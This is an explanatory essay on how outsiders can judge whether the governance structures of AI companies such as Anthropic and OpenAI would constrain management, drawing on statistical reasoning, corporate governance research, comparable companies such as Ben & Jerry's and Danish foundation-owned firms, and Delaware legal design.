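Quiet years are informative only when conflicts are common. If conflicts come in 30% of years, three years in which the overseers don't act are a real warning. Somebody who believes that AI companies face constant conflicts between safety and revenue should therefore worry if the overseers never visibly act. The last two rows show why quiet years rarely settle an argument. A supporter who starts at 80% and a sceptic who starts at 20% are still about 60 percentage points apart after three quiet years.

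Secrecy weakens the evidence further. If outsiders learn of only half of the overseers' actions, three years with no visible action would lower the probability from 50% to about 48%.

Deterrence can even reverse the direction of the evidence. In the table, conflicts are assumed to be equally common under both kinds of structure, but management may avoid conflicts with overseers it expects to stand firm. Suppose visible conflicts come in 2% of years under a working structure and 10% under a failing one. Three quiet years then raise the probability that the structure works only to 50.3%. A conflict in which the overseers acted would lower it to 44%, because disputes would seldom get that far under a working structure. So people who disagree about deterrence can disagree about whether quiet years are evidence for or against a working structure, though either way the evidence is weak.

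### How many conflicts would be enough

If the overseers acted in three conflicts out of three, the likelihood ratio would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the probability in the original example would rise from 50% to more than 98%. Such a large increase from three observations depends on the assumption that there are only two kinds of structure, one whose overseers act in 80% of conflicts and one whose overseers act in 20%.

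A more cautious method lets the failure rate p be any number between 0 and 1. If conflicts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conflicts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Statisticians would reject any higher failure rate because it would give a clean record less than a 5% chance.

If a governance structure has succeeded in all three conflicts it has faced, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 63%. A structure that failed in 63% of conflicts would succeed in the other 37%, so its chance of succeeding three times in a row would be 0.37³, or about 5%. Three successes therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 63%, though they do not show that the rate is probably that high.

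The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of conflicts, so it falls slowly. Ten conflicts without a failure bring it to 26%, and 29 bring it below 10%. At one conflict every ten years, a single company would need 290 years to reach 29 conflicts, and ten companies with the same structure would need 29 years. Even a failure rate of 10% may be too high if one failure could lead to a catastrophe.

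Real conflicts at one company are not independent tests of its governance, because they often involve the same people, and a trustee's win or loss changes what both sides expect next time. Three victories over the same weak chief executive are weaker evidence than three victories at different companies.

### Disputed evidence on ordinary companies

More companies and more years of data would help less than one might expect. Economists have studied governance at ordinary listed companies for decades, with large samples and a public outcome measure, the share price, yet they still disagree about basic questions.

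The best-known study, *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003), counted how many of 24 rules that weaken shareholders' rights, such as staggered boards and limits on calling special meetings, applied at each of about 1,500 large American companies. Companies with 5 or fewer formed a "Democracy" portfolio, and those with 14 or more formed a "Dictatorship" portfolio. A dollar invested in the Democracy portfolio in September 1990 grew to $7.07 by the end of 1999, compared with $3.39 for the Dictatorship portfolio.

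Gompers and colleagues found that the Democracy portfolio beat the other by 0.71 percentage points a month, or about 8.5% a year, after adjusting for market movements, company size and two other known influences on returns. Their margin of error implies a wide 95% range, roughly 2% to 15% a year, even though they followed more than a thousand companies for over nine years.

Gompers and colleagues had better conditions for their study than any AI companies offer, since the rules at most companies hardly changed during the decade. But the companies had chosen their own rules, so the researchers declined to make strong claims about cause. Weak shareholder rights might have led managers to waste money. Managers who foresaw poor results might have adopted protective rules to keep their jobs, although the researchers found no evidence of this. Or something else about the companies might have explained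 both the rules and the returns. Other observable characteristics accounted for up to a third of the difference in performance.

The pattern then disappeared. In *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010) applied the same method to a longer period. They found a gap of 0.69 percentage points a month for 1990–1999, close to the original figure, but could not distinguish the gap from zero for 2000–2008.

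They argue that investors learned to take governance into account. Newspapers, large shareholders and academics all became much more interested in governance around 2001 and 2002. Until then, good earnings at companies with strong shareholder rights had tended to surprise investors and analysts, but afterwards they no longer did. Once share prices reflect the advantage of better rules, buying those shares brings no extra return, even if the rules still help the company. Consistent with this, companies with weaker shareholder rights still had lower market values relative to their assets and worse operating results. Someone looking only at returns after 2000 might have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that governance had stopped mattering.

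The underlying data also had serious errors that took almost two decades to find. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) compared the standard database with the companies' actual charters and found that the governance score was wrong in 83% of the cases they could check. The database listed 27% of companies in 2006 as protecting their directors from certain lawsuits, but under the charters and state laws about 85% did. Correcting the errors removed about a quarter of the return premium reported in the 2003 study, although the researchers could check only about 42% of that study's data.

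The dispute over staggered boards concerns a single rule, which nearly 60% of large companies had in the 1990s. Critics think it protects bad managers from removal, while supporters think it lets good managers invest for the long term without fearing a takeover. Researchers usually judge the rule's effect by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

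*The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) found that companies with staggered boards were worth less than other companies, and gave some evidence that the boards were a cause. *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2014) found the same difference, but when it tracked individual companies using data from 1978 to 2011, it reported that Tobin's Q rose by 3.7% when a company adopted a staggered board and fell by as much when it dropped one. Cremers, Litov and Sepe think that low value leads companies to adopt staggered boards, which would make the boards look harmful in a simple comparison between companies.

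Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon (2018), in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, rejected both results. Using a sample of up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013, they first reproduced the negative effect of about 2% of value. This effect became statistically insignificant when they controlled for more company characteristics, and shrank to nearly zero when they also controlled for five other rules that protect managers. The positive effect lost significance when they split the period in two to allow for changes in the companies over time.

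Cremers, Sepe and Masconale (2019) replied in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?* that these tests were too weak to find an effect. They built artificial data that contained an effect, and the tests usually missed it. Companies seldom change their board structure, so even a large sample contains few changes, and cutting it in half leaves fewer.

Researchers also disagree about the results of a natural experiment. In 2010 two Delaware court rulings, a few weeks apart, first weakened staggered boards at some companies and then restored them. If investors think these boards reduce value, shares in those companies should have risen after the first ruling and fallen after the second. Cohen and Wang (2013), in *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?*, found evidence that investors did see them as harmful. Amihud (2016), in *The Effect of Staggered Boards on Stock Value*,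 describes work with Stoyan Stoyanov that found no significant effect from the same rulings. Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, reported that their result held up in a wide range of further tests.

Daines and colleagues reached a different result again when they studied the Massachusetts law. They matched companies that the law had forced to adopt staggered boards with similar companies elsewhere, and followed both from 1984 to 1997. Tobin's Q rose by an average of 14.3% at the affected companies over the seven years after the law. Investment, patents and profits rose too, mostly at young companies and those that spent heavily on research. In separate data on the largest listed companies, staggered boards were associated with higher value at young companies and lower value at mature ones. This pattern is only a correlation, but it may help explain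 why studies of different companies disagree.

If the effect of a common rule depends on a company's age and business, even a well-established average effect would not show what the rule does at Anthropic or OpenAI. The studies also measured value to shareholders, which is a poor guide to whether overseers protect a public mission. Gompers and colleagues, Bebchuk and colleagues, and Amihud and colleagues all excluded companies with more than one class of shares, because the voting rules at those companies are so different. That would have excluded Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic.

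But the comparison has limits, because much of the argument is about average effects of a few percent of a company's value, which are hard to separate from everything else that moves a share price. If a board tries to stop a release and the company ignores it, the failure is clear without statistical analysis. Outsiders can therefore learn much more from a single conflict than from a long stretch of ordinary results.

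### What documents can show in advance

Some weaknesses are visible before a governance structure has any track record. A lawyer can take a specific decision, such as delaying a model that management wants to release, and check the documents for who can order the delay, who can refuse, and what happens if management releases the model anyway. If the documents don't cover one of these points, the structure has a legal gap. For example, Anthropic's prospectus leaves unclear who has the final say on releases.

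Conflicts of interest are easy to find by listing who appoints the overseers, who pays them and what they would lose by angering management. The overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and its business is a source of pressure on the overseers that can be seen before any dispute begins, though it does not prove that they would give way.

A reader of the documents can also look for missing information rights by checking whether overseers receive test results automatically or only on request, who can report to them directly, and what management may withhold.

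An override is a rule that lets shareholders, founders, employees or others overrule, amend or end the structure. Outsiders can count the votes it needs and see who holds them, as with the shareholders' power to change Anthropic's Trust. If the overseers would have to oppose the same people who could use an override, the overseers' power may last only until those people use it. But an override can also be a sensible safeguard, so finding one calls for further assessment.

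These checks can be better evidence than several quiet years. Suppose that a careful reading would find a serious defect in 50% of failing structures and 10% of working ones. If a structure starts with a 50% chance of working, finding a defect would lower that chance to about 17%. Finding none would raise it only to about 64%, because a structure with good documents can still have timid overseers.

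## What older companies with similar structures can teach

Documents can expose a structure's defects, but they give little idea of whether overseers would resist pressure. The track records of older companies can help with that. The usual method, reference-class reasoning, is to choose past cases that resemble the new one, count how often they turned out well, and adjust for the differences. For example, an insurer estimates a new driver's risk by starting with the accident rate of drivers of the same age and adjusting for the car. But the insurer has data on millions of drivers, while only a few companies resemble Anthropic or OpenAI, and people disagree about which ones.

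### How the choice of companies changes the answer

Fried and Reiter consider only companies with outside investors, overseers who choose their own successors and can override those investors, and a mission sharply at odds with profit. They find three such companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In two of the three, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors had no power to remove the overseers, and both companies had a public breakdown.

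Widening the class slightly lowers the failure rate. The Hershey Company, an American chocolate maker, and Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug maker, also have outside investors and a controlling body whose members choose their successors. If both count as successes, the failure rate is two out of four. Adding the 394 Danish companies described below would bring it under 1%, if none of them had a comparable breakdown. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per company or per year. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its breakdown and OpenAI's for-profit arm went between four and five, so the two failures come to about 8% a year.

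Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control them need the companies' profits, Hershey's to run a school and Novo Nordisk's mainly to fund research. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* similarly distinguishes businesses that a nonprofit controls to earn income from those it controls to keep them faithful to its mission. Overseers who depend on the income have less reason to give it up, which is a good reason to put less weight on Hershey and Novo Nordisk. But the two purposes can overlap. The OpenAI Foundation controls its business for the sake of the mission and also owns a large stake in it. And if Anthropic is right that safety and commercial success mostly support each other, it resembles Novo Nordisk more than Fried and Reiter allow.

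Even overseers who need the profits can end up in serious conflict. In 2002 Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company so that the school's wealth would not depend on chocolate. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees dropped the sale. Whether Hershey counts as a success depends on whether one cares about the school's finances, the town, or a public official's power to stop trustees.

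The narrow class has a different problem because it includes OpenAI, one of the companies being judged. That leaves Ben & Jerry's as the only source of outside evidence about OpenAI.

Adjusting for differences leaves even more room for opinion. Someone who starts from 8% a year might lower the figure for Anthropic because the shareholders' power to change the Trust may restrain its trustees. Someone else might raise it because an AI company faces more conflicts than an ice cream maker. Neither has data on the size of the adjustment. The method still helps expose disagreements, because people have to say which companies they have in mind and why.

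### Danish companies that belong to foundations

The best statistics come from Denmark, where industrial foundations control many companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. An industrial foundation is an independent nonprofit whose main goal is to preserve a business. A founder gives it a controlling stake and cannot take that stake back. The foundation has no owners, and its board usually chooses its own successors, so no shareholder can replace a board that performs badly.

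In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) followed 394 Danish companies from 2003 to 2012, all of them controlled by such foundations in 2003. They compared these companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies, and separately with large companies and with family-owned ones. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, with equity funding 52% of their assets on average, against 42% at other companies. Their ownership changed less, and fewer of their managers left after the researchers adjusted for the number of managers at each company. They scored only slightly higher on an index of long-term behaviour (0.48 against 0.46).

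The largest difference was in survival. In the paper's figures, a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving past the age of 40, three times the 10% chance for other companies. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen making a stronger claim than these figures support, that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies.

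Part of that gap comes from company size and survivorship bias. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, and larger companies are generally less likely to fail. Founders also tend to hand a company over to a foundation late, often some 30 years after starting it, so businesses that died young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The study's survival curves allow a rough check for this bias. Of the companies that reached age 30, 80% of the ordinary ones were gone by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones, so a large difference remains after the early years.

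Selection is harder to rule out, because founders of cautious, steadily profitable companies may be the ones who choose foundations. Thomsen and colleagues accept that causation may partly run this way. They also found that foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely than family-owned ones to close or be absorbed by another company, so some of the benefit may come from having a committed owner of any kind.

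Economic theory predicted that managers with no owner above them would run their companies inefficiently. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, examined the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned ones did slightly better than companies with personal or dispersed owners. One possible explanation is that foundation boards were paying attention. This fits the 2018 study's finding that, after a loss-making year, departures of managers rose more at foundation-owned companies than at others, with the clearest difference against family companies. The data do not separate dismissals from resignations.

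Neither study shows that a foundation kept a public mission. Most industrial foundations treat the company's survival as a goal in itself, so a long life is a success by their standard. Survival alone would not be a success for Anthropic or OpenAI, because a company can last a century by dropping its principles whenever they would lose it money, and one that takes its mission seriously might have to shrink or close. A company's age, debt and profit don't show whether its foundation ever turned down money for the public's sake. The Danish evidence is more useful against the narrower worry that overseers who answer to no shareholder will ruin the business, since in Denmark they mostly have not.

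### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's provides much better evidence about conflict, though it is only one company. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to give the new subsidiary a board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, and independent directors held the other nine. Only the independent directors could choose or remove one another.

As Fried and Reiter read the contracts, this board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that a majority of directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand, and it directed the company's charitable giving. Unilever kept control of nearly everything else, including finances, operations and the appointment of the chief executive, who was in charge of all the staff.

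The independent directors seem to have won at least one early dispute. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and, by their account, Unilever agreed to keep the factory open. They described the episode in a lawsuit 14 years later, so a count of public fights before then would have missed this success.

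The open conflict began over Israel. Activists had pressed the board since about 2014 to end sales in the territories Israel occupied in 1967, and in July 2020 the directors told management to plan for it. The Israeli licensee could not easily comply, because Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added a promise to the announcement to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors had not agreed to that sentence and complained publicly the same day.

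American senators protested, several states sold their Unilever shares, and an activist investor joined Unilever's board. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The ice cream dispute cannot account for all of the fall, since Unilever also published disappointing results at about the time of the announcement.

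The independent directors sued Unilever in July 2022, after it had permanently handed the Israeli business to the licensee. They won some concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, with Unilever's consent, and it agreed to buy from a group of Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever then rejected Mittal's first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked their statements on Israel and threatened to dismantle the board. They later added that it had suppressed posts about Donald Trump. Unilever denied the claims.

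In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. In early 2026 only the parent company's two appointees were left. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose new directors. The former directors asked the court to let them challenge the new rules.

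That dispute was still going on in autumn 2026. Co-founder Ben Cohen said Magnum was destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising Trump, while Magnum called the brand a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). In July the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity the company had funded, said it might be unable to keep operating unless its funding resumed. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). A federal judge threw out most of the lawsuit in August but allowed claims about payments and governance to continue (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). In September, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Claims Journal, 2026)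 reported Magnum's allegations about Mittal's treatment of others.

Fried and Reiter see the case as a warning against giving overseers too much freedom. They also doubt that the Israel decision fell within the board's mission, which the company's articles called "nonpartisan" and which had centred on matters such as sustainable farming. The directors, however, saw the sales as inconsistent with the company's values. The 2022 settlement ended that lawsuit before a court could decide who was right.

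The same events also support nearly the opposite reading, that the overseers had too little power for the fight they chose. They could object to a use of the brand, but the parent company controlled the staff, the website and the money. It also changed the rules on who could be a director, though a court may still rule that it had no right to. On either reading, the directors misjudged what they could enforce. The people had also changed since the negotiations of 2000. Mittal became chair in 2018, and Fried told Gioino that anyone designing such a structure should "imagine successors who are not as congenial".

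### Oversight bodies at technology companies

Meta's Oversight Board has more secure funding than the Ben & Jerry's directors had, but its powers are narrow. Meta, then called Facebook, launched the board in 2020 to review decisions about posts on its platforms. The company put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, so it could not take that money back after an unwelcome ruling, although the board still needs later payments. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but not its policy advice.

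Two cases show how the limit works. In 2021 the board upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but rejected the open-ended penalty, and Meta replaced it with a two-year suspension. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and advised it to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its hate speech rules and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. Meta has generally done what it promised, but the promise covers few decisions that matter much to its business.

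Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in March 2019, could only give advice on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of its eight members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council little more than a week after announcing it. The episode is good evidence that employees can help end an oversight body, but because the council never met, it isn't evidence of how advisers would behave in a dispute with management.

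When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board as part of the sale, but Google never published the names of its members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over their most powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because its parent paid for its research and in 2019 had written off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group. Founders are in a much weaker position if they try to negotiate for a power after selling a company than if they write it into the company's certificate of incorporation before the sale.

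### Newspaper trusts

The New York Times Company is closer to Anthropic in legal form, and Lichtenberg also compares the two. A family trust holds most of a special class of shares that elects about 70% of the directors, and one of the trust's stated purposes is to protect the newspaper's independence. In 2007 a Morgan Stanley fund campaigned to end this arrangement, and public shareholders withheld about 42% of their votes from the directors up for election. The family refused to change the arrangement, and the fund sold its stake later that year.

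So a trust that elects most of a listed company's board can withstand angry investors. But members of the family owned shares and were defending their own control as well as the newspaper's independence. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, which makes them more impartial but perhaps less determined to resist investors.

Britain's Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian and has no outside shareholders, has faced pressure from management instead. In 1966 the company's chairman, Laurence Scott, tried to merge the loss-making newspaper with The Times. The editor and the trust's chairman resisted, The Times found another buyer, and the merger did not happen. In December 2024 the trust approved the sale of its Sunday paper, The Observer, despite strikes by its journalists. The dispute shows that people can still disagree about what a trust's mission requires after almost ninety years. The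 journalists saw the sale as a betrayal of the trust's purpose, while the trust argued that it would secure the paper's future.

### Other listed public benefit corporations

Listed public benefit corporations (PBCs) have the least informative records, although they seem an obvious comparison for Anthropic. Besides Lemonade and Warby Parker, ABC News names Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies. Veeva went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021.

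All three companies' purposes fit comfortably with their business. Veeva aims to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs. Lemonade gives part of its unclaimed insurance premiums to charities its customers choose, and Warby Parker distributes glasses to people in need as it sells them to others. These commitments cost money, but the companies can plan for the cost, and the commitments may win them customers.

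The records of the three companies show that investors will buy shares in a public benefit corporation. But none of the three is widely known to have had to choose between its purpose and a large profit, as it might if an unsuitable buyer made a generous takeover bid or a very profitable product harmed the people it was meant to help. They also lack a separate body that elects directors to protect the purpose.

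### Which lessons carry over to AI companies

Some lessons depend little on the industry:

- Overseers need influence over the people who carry out decisions. The Ben & Jerry's directors could not choose the chief executive, who changed their announcement. Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation are in a stronger position, because they elect most or all of the board that appoints the chief executive.
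- Rules about who may serve can matter as much as the overseers' powers. Magnum needed only a term limit and a code of conduct to lose every independent director, so it is worth checking who can change such rules at an AI company.
- Yearly funding gives the payer leverage. Unilever stopped paying the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in 2025 during a dispute over an audit, whereas Meta could not take back what it had put in trust.
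- A structure has to work with people its founders never met, since a conflict may come decades after the first overseers have left.

Other lessons apply poorly to AI companies. Foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for most of their own growth, and Thomsen and colleagues warn that many cannot. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round in February 2026, so its overseers have to consider whether a decision will deter future investors. That is much less of a concern for the foundation that controls an established brewery.

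The older bodies also had more time. Ben & Jerry's announced its decision on Israel 17 months before the licence expired, and Meta's Oversight Board took more than three months to rule on Trump's suspension. An AI developer can release several models in 17 months. Overseers who meet a few times a year might do well at a newspaper, but at an AI company they might learn of a dangerous release too late to stop it.

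Staff have more power at AI companies because a few researchers can take much of what they know to a competitor. At OpenAI in 2023, most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Employees can also press management to respect the mission, as Google's staff have tried to do. The calm record of Danish manufacturers is therefore a poor guide to how a dispute at an AI company would go.

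AI companies differ most from these older companies in the harm they could do. Unilever survived its quarrel with Ben & Jerry's, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a catastrophe that an AI model helped someone cause might be impossible to undo. The Danish averages are little reassurance because hardly any of those companies could do harm on that scale.

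## How lawyers and founders design without a precedent

None of these older companies was similar enough to Anthropic for its founders to copy. The founders and their lawyers had to use statutes and argument to work out what a court would accept and how the structure might fail. Morley and colleagues published their reasoning in 2023, and Anthropic published an account the same year. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the design, but they explain most of its features.

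### From the problem to the Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted the company to restrain itself until law and custom caught up with AI. According to Morley and colleagues, they also believed that it could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales. The lawyers therefore needed a structure that committed the company to caution and still let investors make money.

PBC status left the directors free to put safety ahead of profit, but gave nobody the job of making them do so. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". With that status alone, shareholders would have elected every director and could have replaced any who used that flexibility too often.

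Anthropic lacked somebody with a shareholder's power over directors and no financial interest in the company. Delaware law attaches that power to shares, so the lawyers created the Class T stock, whose holder Anthropic calls "a different kind of stockholder".

Somebody then had to hold the stock. Morley and colleagues do not list the holders they rejected, but the obvious candidates have problems. A founder might change their mind, or die and leave the shares to heirs. Another company would have owners with their own interests. An ordinary trust needs beneficiaries who can enforce it, and "humanity" is too large a group to sue. A purpose trust needs no beneficiaries, and a Delaware statute lets the people who create it name who may enforce it. The Trust's purpose copies the company's, so trustees and directors are supposed to balance profit, the people the company affects and the mission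 in the same way.

The design lets trustees choose and replace directors but gives them no direct power over company decisions. Anthropic expected its board to go on making the important choices and the Trust to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees receive advance notice of some actions that could significantly change the company, but they cannot veto them. An advantage of this design is that courts and investors understand board elections well. Its disadvantage is that trustees who dislike a decision must persuade the directors or replace them, and every director they choose also owes duties to the shareholders. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, investors and clients asked whether Anthropic's board could do the same. Israel told them it could not, citing directors' duties to shareholders. TIME concluded that those duties also limit the Trust's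 influence.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees have since had the right to elect their successors. They serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. They must consult the directors and chief executive they supervise about appointments, but those people have no vote. Morley and colleagues present this arrangement as a balance between independence and a close working relationship.

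### A gradual start and a "modest experiment"

At first the Trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, with the Trust choosing a majority within four years at the latest. Fundraising sped up this schedule. TIME, which reviewed the incorporation documents, reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had already passed the milestones that would give the Trust a second seat that July and a third in November.

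Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. It wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure, and it guessed that a company works best with few people involved in its decisions while it is young, but needs more checks as it matures and affects more outsiders.

The gradual start limited what anyone could learn about the Trust, because nobody could see how it would behave with a majority while it could elect only one or two directors. By the time it could elect a majority, the company was larger and mistakes could do more harm. Tying the steps to fundraising makes some sense, because a richer company can build more powerful models. But the Trust's power then grew as investors put more money into Anthropic, whether or not the trustees had shown good judgment.

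Morley and colleagues call the Trust "a kind of modest experiment", and Anthropic wrote that it was not yet ready to offer the design as an example to others. The company wanted to stop people from bypassing the Trust when the stakes were high, but it thought designers rarely get such a structure right on the first try. It therefore included several ways to amend the structure, one of which lets a large enough majority of shareholders act without the trustees. Experimenters normally state in advance which result would count against their hypothesis, but neither account includes such a statement. Without one, supporters can treat almost any outcome as a useful finding.

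Outsiders know less about the search for weaknesses before the launch. Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, contained a forerunner called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. It was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to "red-team" the design, which means attacking it to find its flaws. The people Anthropic names are Morley; Berger, Simmerman and other lawyers at Wilson Sonsini; and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors. They both designed the structure and attacked it. Designers know where to look, but they may still hold the assumption that made them miss a flaw in the first place. Anthropic's account does not list the attacks they tried or the changes they made in response.

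### Reasoning where no court has ruled

When no court has ruled on a structure, lawyers have to predict what one would decide. They usually start with parts that a statute already allows. Delaware judges make this easier with a doctrine called independent legal significance. If a company follows one section of the corporate statute correctly, its action is valid even if another section would have imposed stricter conditions on the same result. Lawyers can therefore check the special shares against one provision and the purpose trust against another. Passing both checks is good evidence that the structure is valid, but it does not settle how the parts will affect one another. For instance, no section covers what a director should do when the trustees who elected her disagree with the founders who run the company.

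When there is no precedent, lawyers reason by analogy. Morley and colleagues compare the trustees, who choose their own successors, with the directors of a hospital. An analogy is strong if both cases share the feature that matters to the question. Hospitals are good evidence that a board can lawfully choose its own members and keep an organisation running, but not that such a board will resist investors, because a nonprofit hospital has none. State attorneys general also supervise charitable hospitals, whereas Morley and colleagues name the company and its long-standing shareholders as the Trust's enforcers, and these enforcers may prefer passive trustees.

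A client who wants a firmer prediction can ask a law firm for a reasoned opinion, a letter that states the firm's conclusion, the arguments on each side and the facts it has assumed. By convention, firms write that a court "would" reach a result when they are confident and "should" when real doubt remains. A letter about the Trust might conclude that a court "should" uphold the election of a director, assuming that shareholders properly approved the certificate of incorporation and that the trustees acted for the Trust's purpose. A careful reader checks the assumptions first, because the letter offers no protection if the dispute turns out to be about whether the trustees acted for that purpose.

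Good drafters also plan for a court rejecting part of what they wrote. A severability clause is meant to keep the rest of a document in force if a court strikes down one part, and a drafter can add a weaker version of a clause to take over if the stronger one fails. As a related precaution, the Trust has an administrative trustee in addition to its five voting trustees. This is a Delaware trust institution with few powers, and its role is to make sure that Delaware's courts and law govern any dispute, since courts elsewhere might be less familiar with purpose trusts.

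### A lawsuit over a delayed model

Another method is to play through a hostile scenario and write the best case for the other side. Israel described the conflict behind one such scenario to TIME: a company benefits from having the best model on the market for longer, while its safety researchers gain confidence from more time to test.

Suppose that Anthropic's board votes four to three to hold back a finished model for six months because of worrying test results. The company misses its revenue forecast, its shares fall by a fifth, and a fund with $3 million worth of shares sues the four directors. The fund owns enough to sue, because the threshold at a listed PBC is at most $2 million. It could make these claims:

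| What the fund alleges | The directors' answer | What would weaken the answer |
|---|---|---|
| They failed to balance shareholders' interests against the mission | They were informed, had no personal interest, and made a choice a sensible person could make | Minutes that never mention the cost to shareholders |
| They obeyed the trustees instead of using their own judgment | The Trust can elect and remove directors but cannot order them to vote a certain way | A message from a trustee telling them how to vote |
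| The Trust's shares are invalid, so the four were never properly elected | The certificate of incorporation creates the shares, and Delaware law allows such classes | A mistake in how the company adopted or amended the certificate |

The fund would probably lose on these facts. Israel thinks PBC status makes it harder for shareholders to sue a board that puts safety ahead of profit, and the lenient standard in the Delaware statute supports that view.

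The exercise is still useful because designers can act on the last column. Directors should see an estimate of the lost revenue before they vote, and the minutes should record that they discussed it. Trustees should ask questions and avoid giving instructions, but trustees who never press a director may have less influence when it matters.

Lawyers then change one fact at a time. If the same board instead released the model early and it harmed somebody, the public would have no way to enforce the mission in court, as far as Israel knew. The design therefore protects a cautious board from its investors much better than it protects the public from a careless board.

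The directors' legal defences do little to help if the fund never sues and investors decline to invest more. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that a board short of money might feel obliged to accept a large technology company as a partner. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Lawyers can trace that authority through the documents, but whether it would survive depends mostly on how much the directors fear the consequences.

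### How a court upset a common practice

Lawyers sometimes rely on a term because it is widely used, even though no court has ruled on it. A dispute over Moelis & Company, an investment bank, shows why that is risky.

Founders often want to keep control after they sell shares to the public. *Chancery Rejects Validity of “New Wave” Stockholder Agreement Terms* (Ongun, Whoriskey and Sattler, 2024) describes two ways to do this: shares with extra votes, and agreements that give the earlier owners broad rights. Moelis signed such an agreement with its founder in 2014. It required the board to get the founder's consent for eighteen kinds of action and limited the board's freedom to decide its own size, membership and committees. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023.

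In February 2024 a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, held many of these terms void because they were in a private agreement. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company unless the corporate statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Akin's *Delaware Chancery’s Moelis II Decision Provides Cautionary Tale for Boards and Activists* reports the court's view that a company can restrict its board in this way only through the certificate. Another law firm, Goodwin (2024), pointed out that most or all of the rejected terms would have been valid if the founder's lawyers had put them in the certificate.

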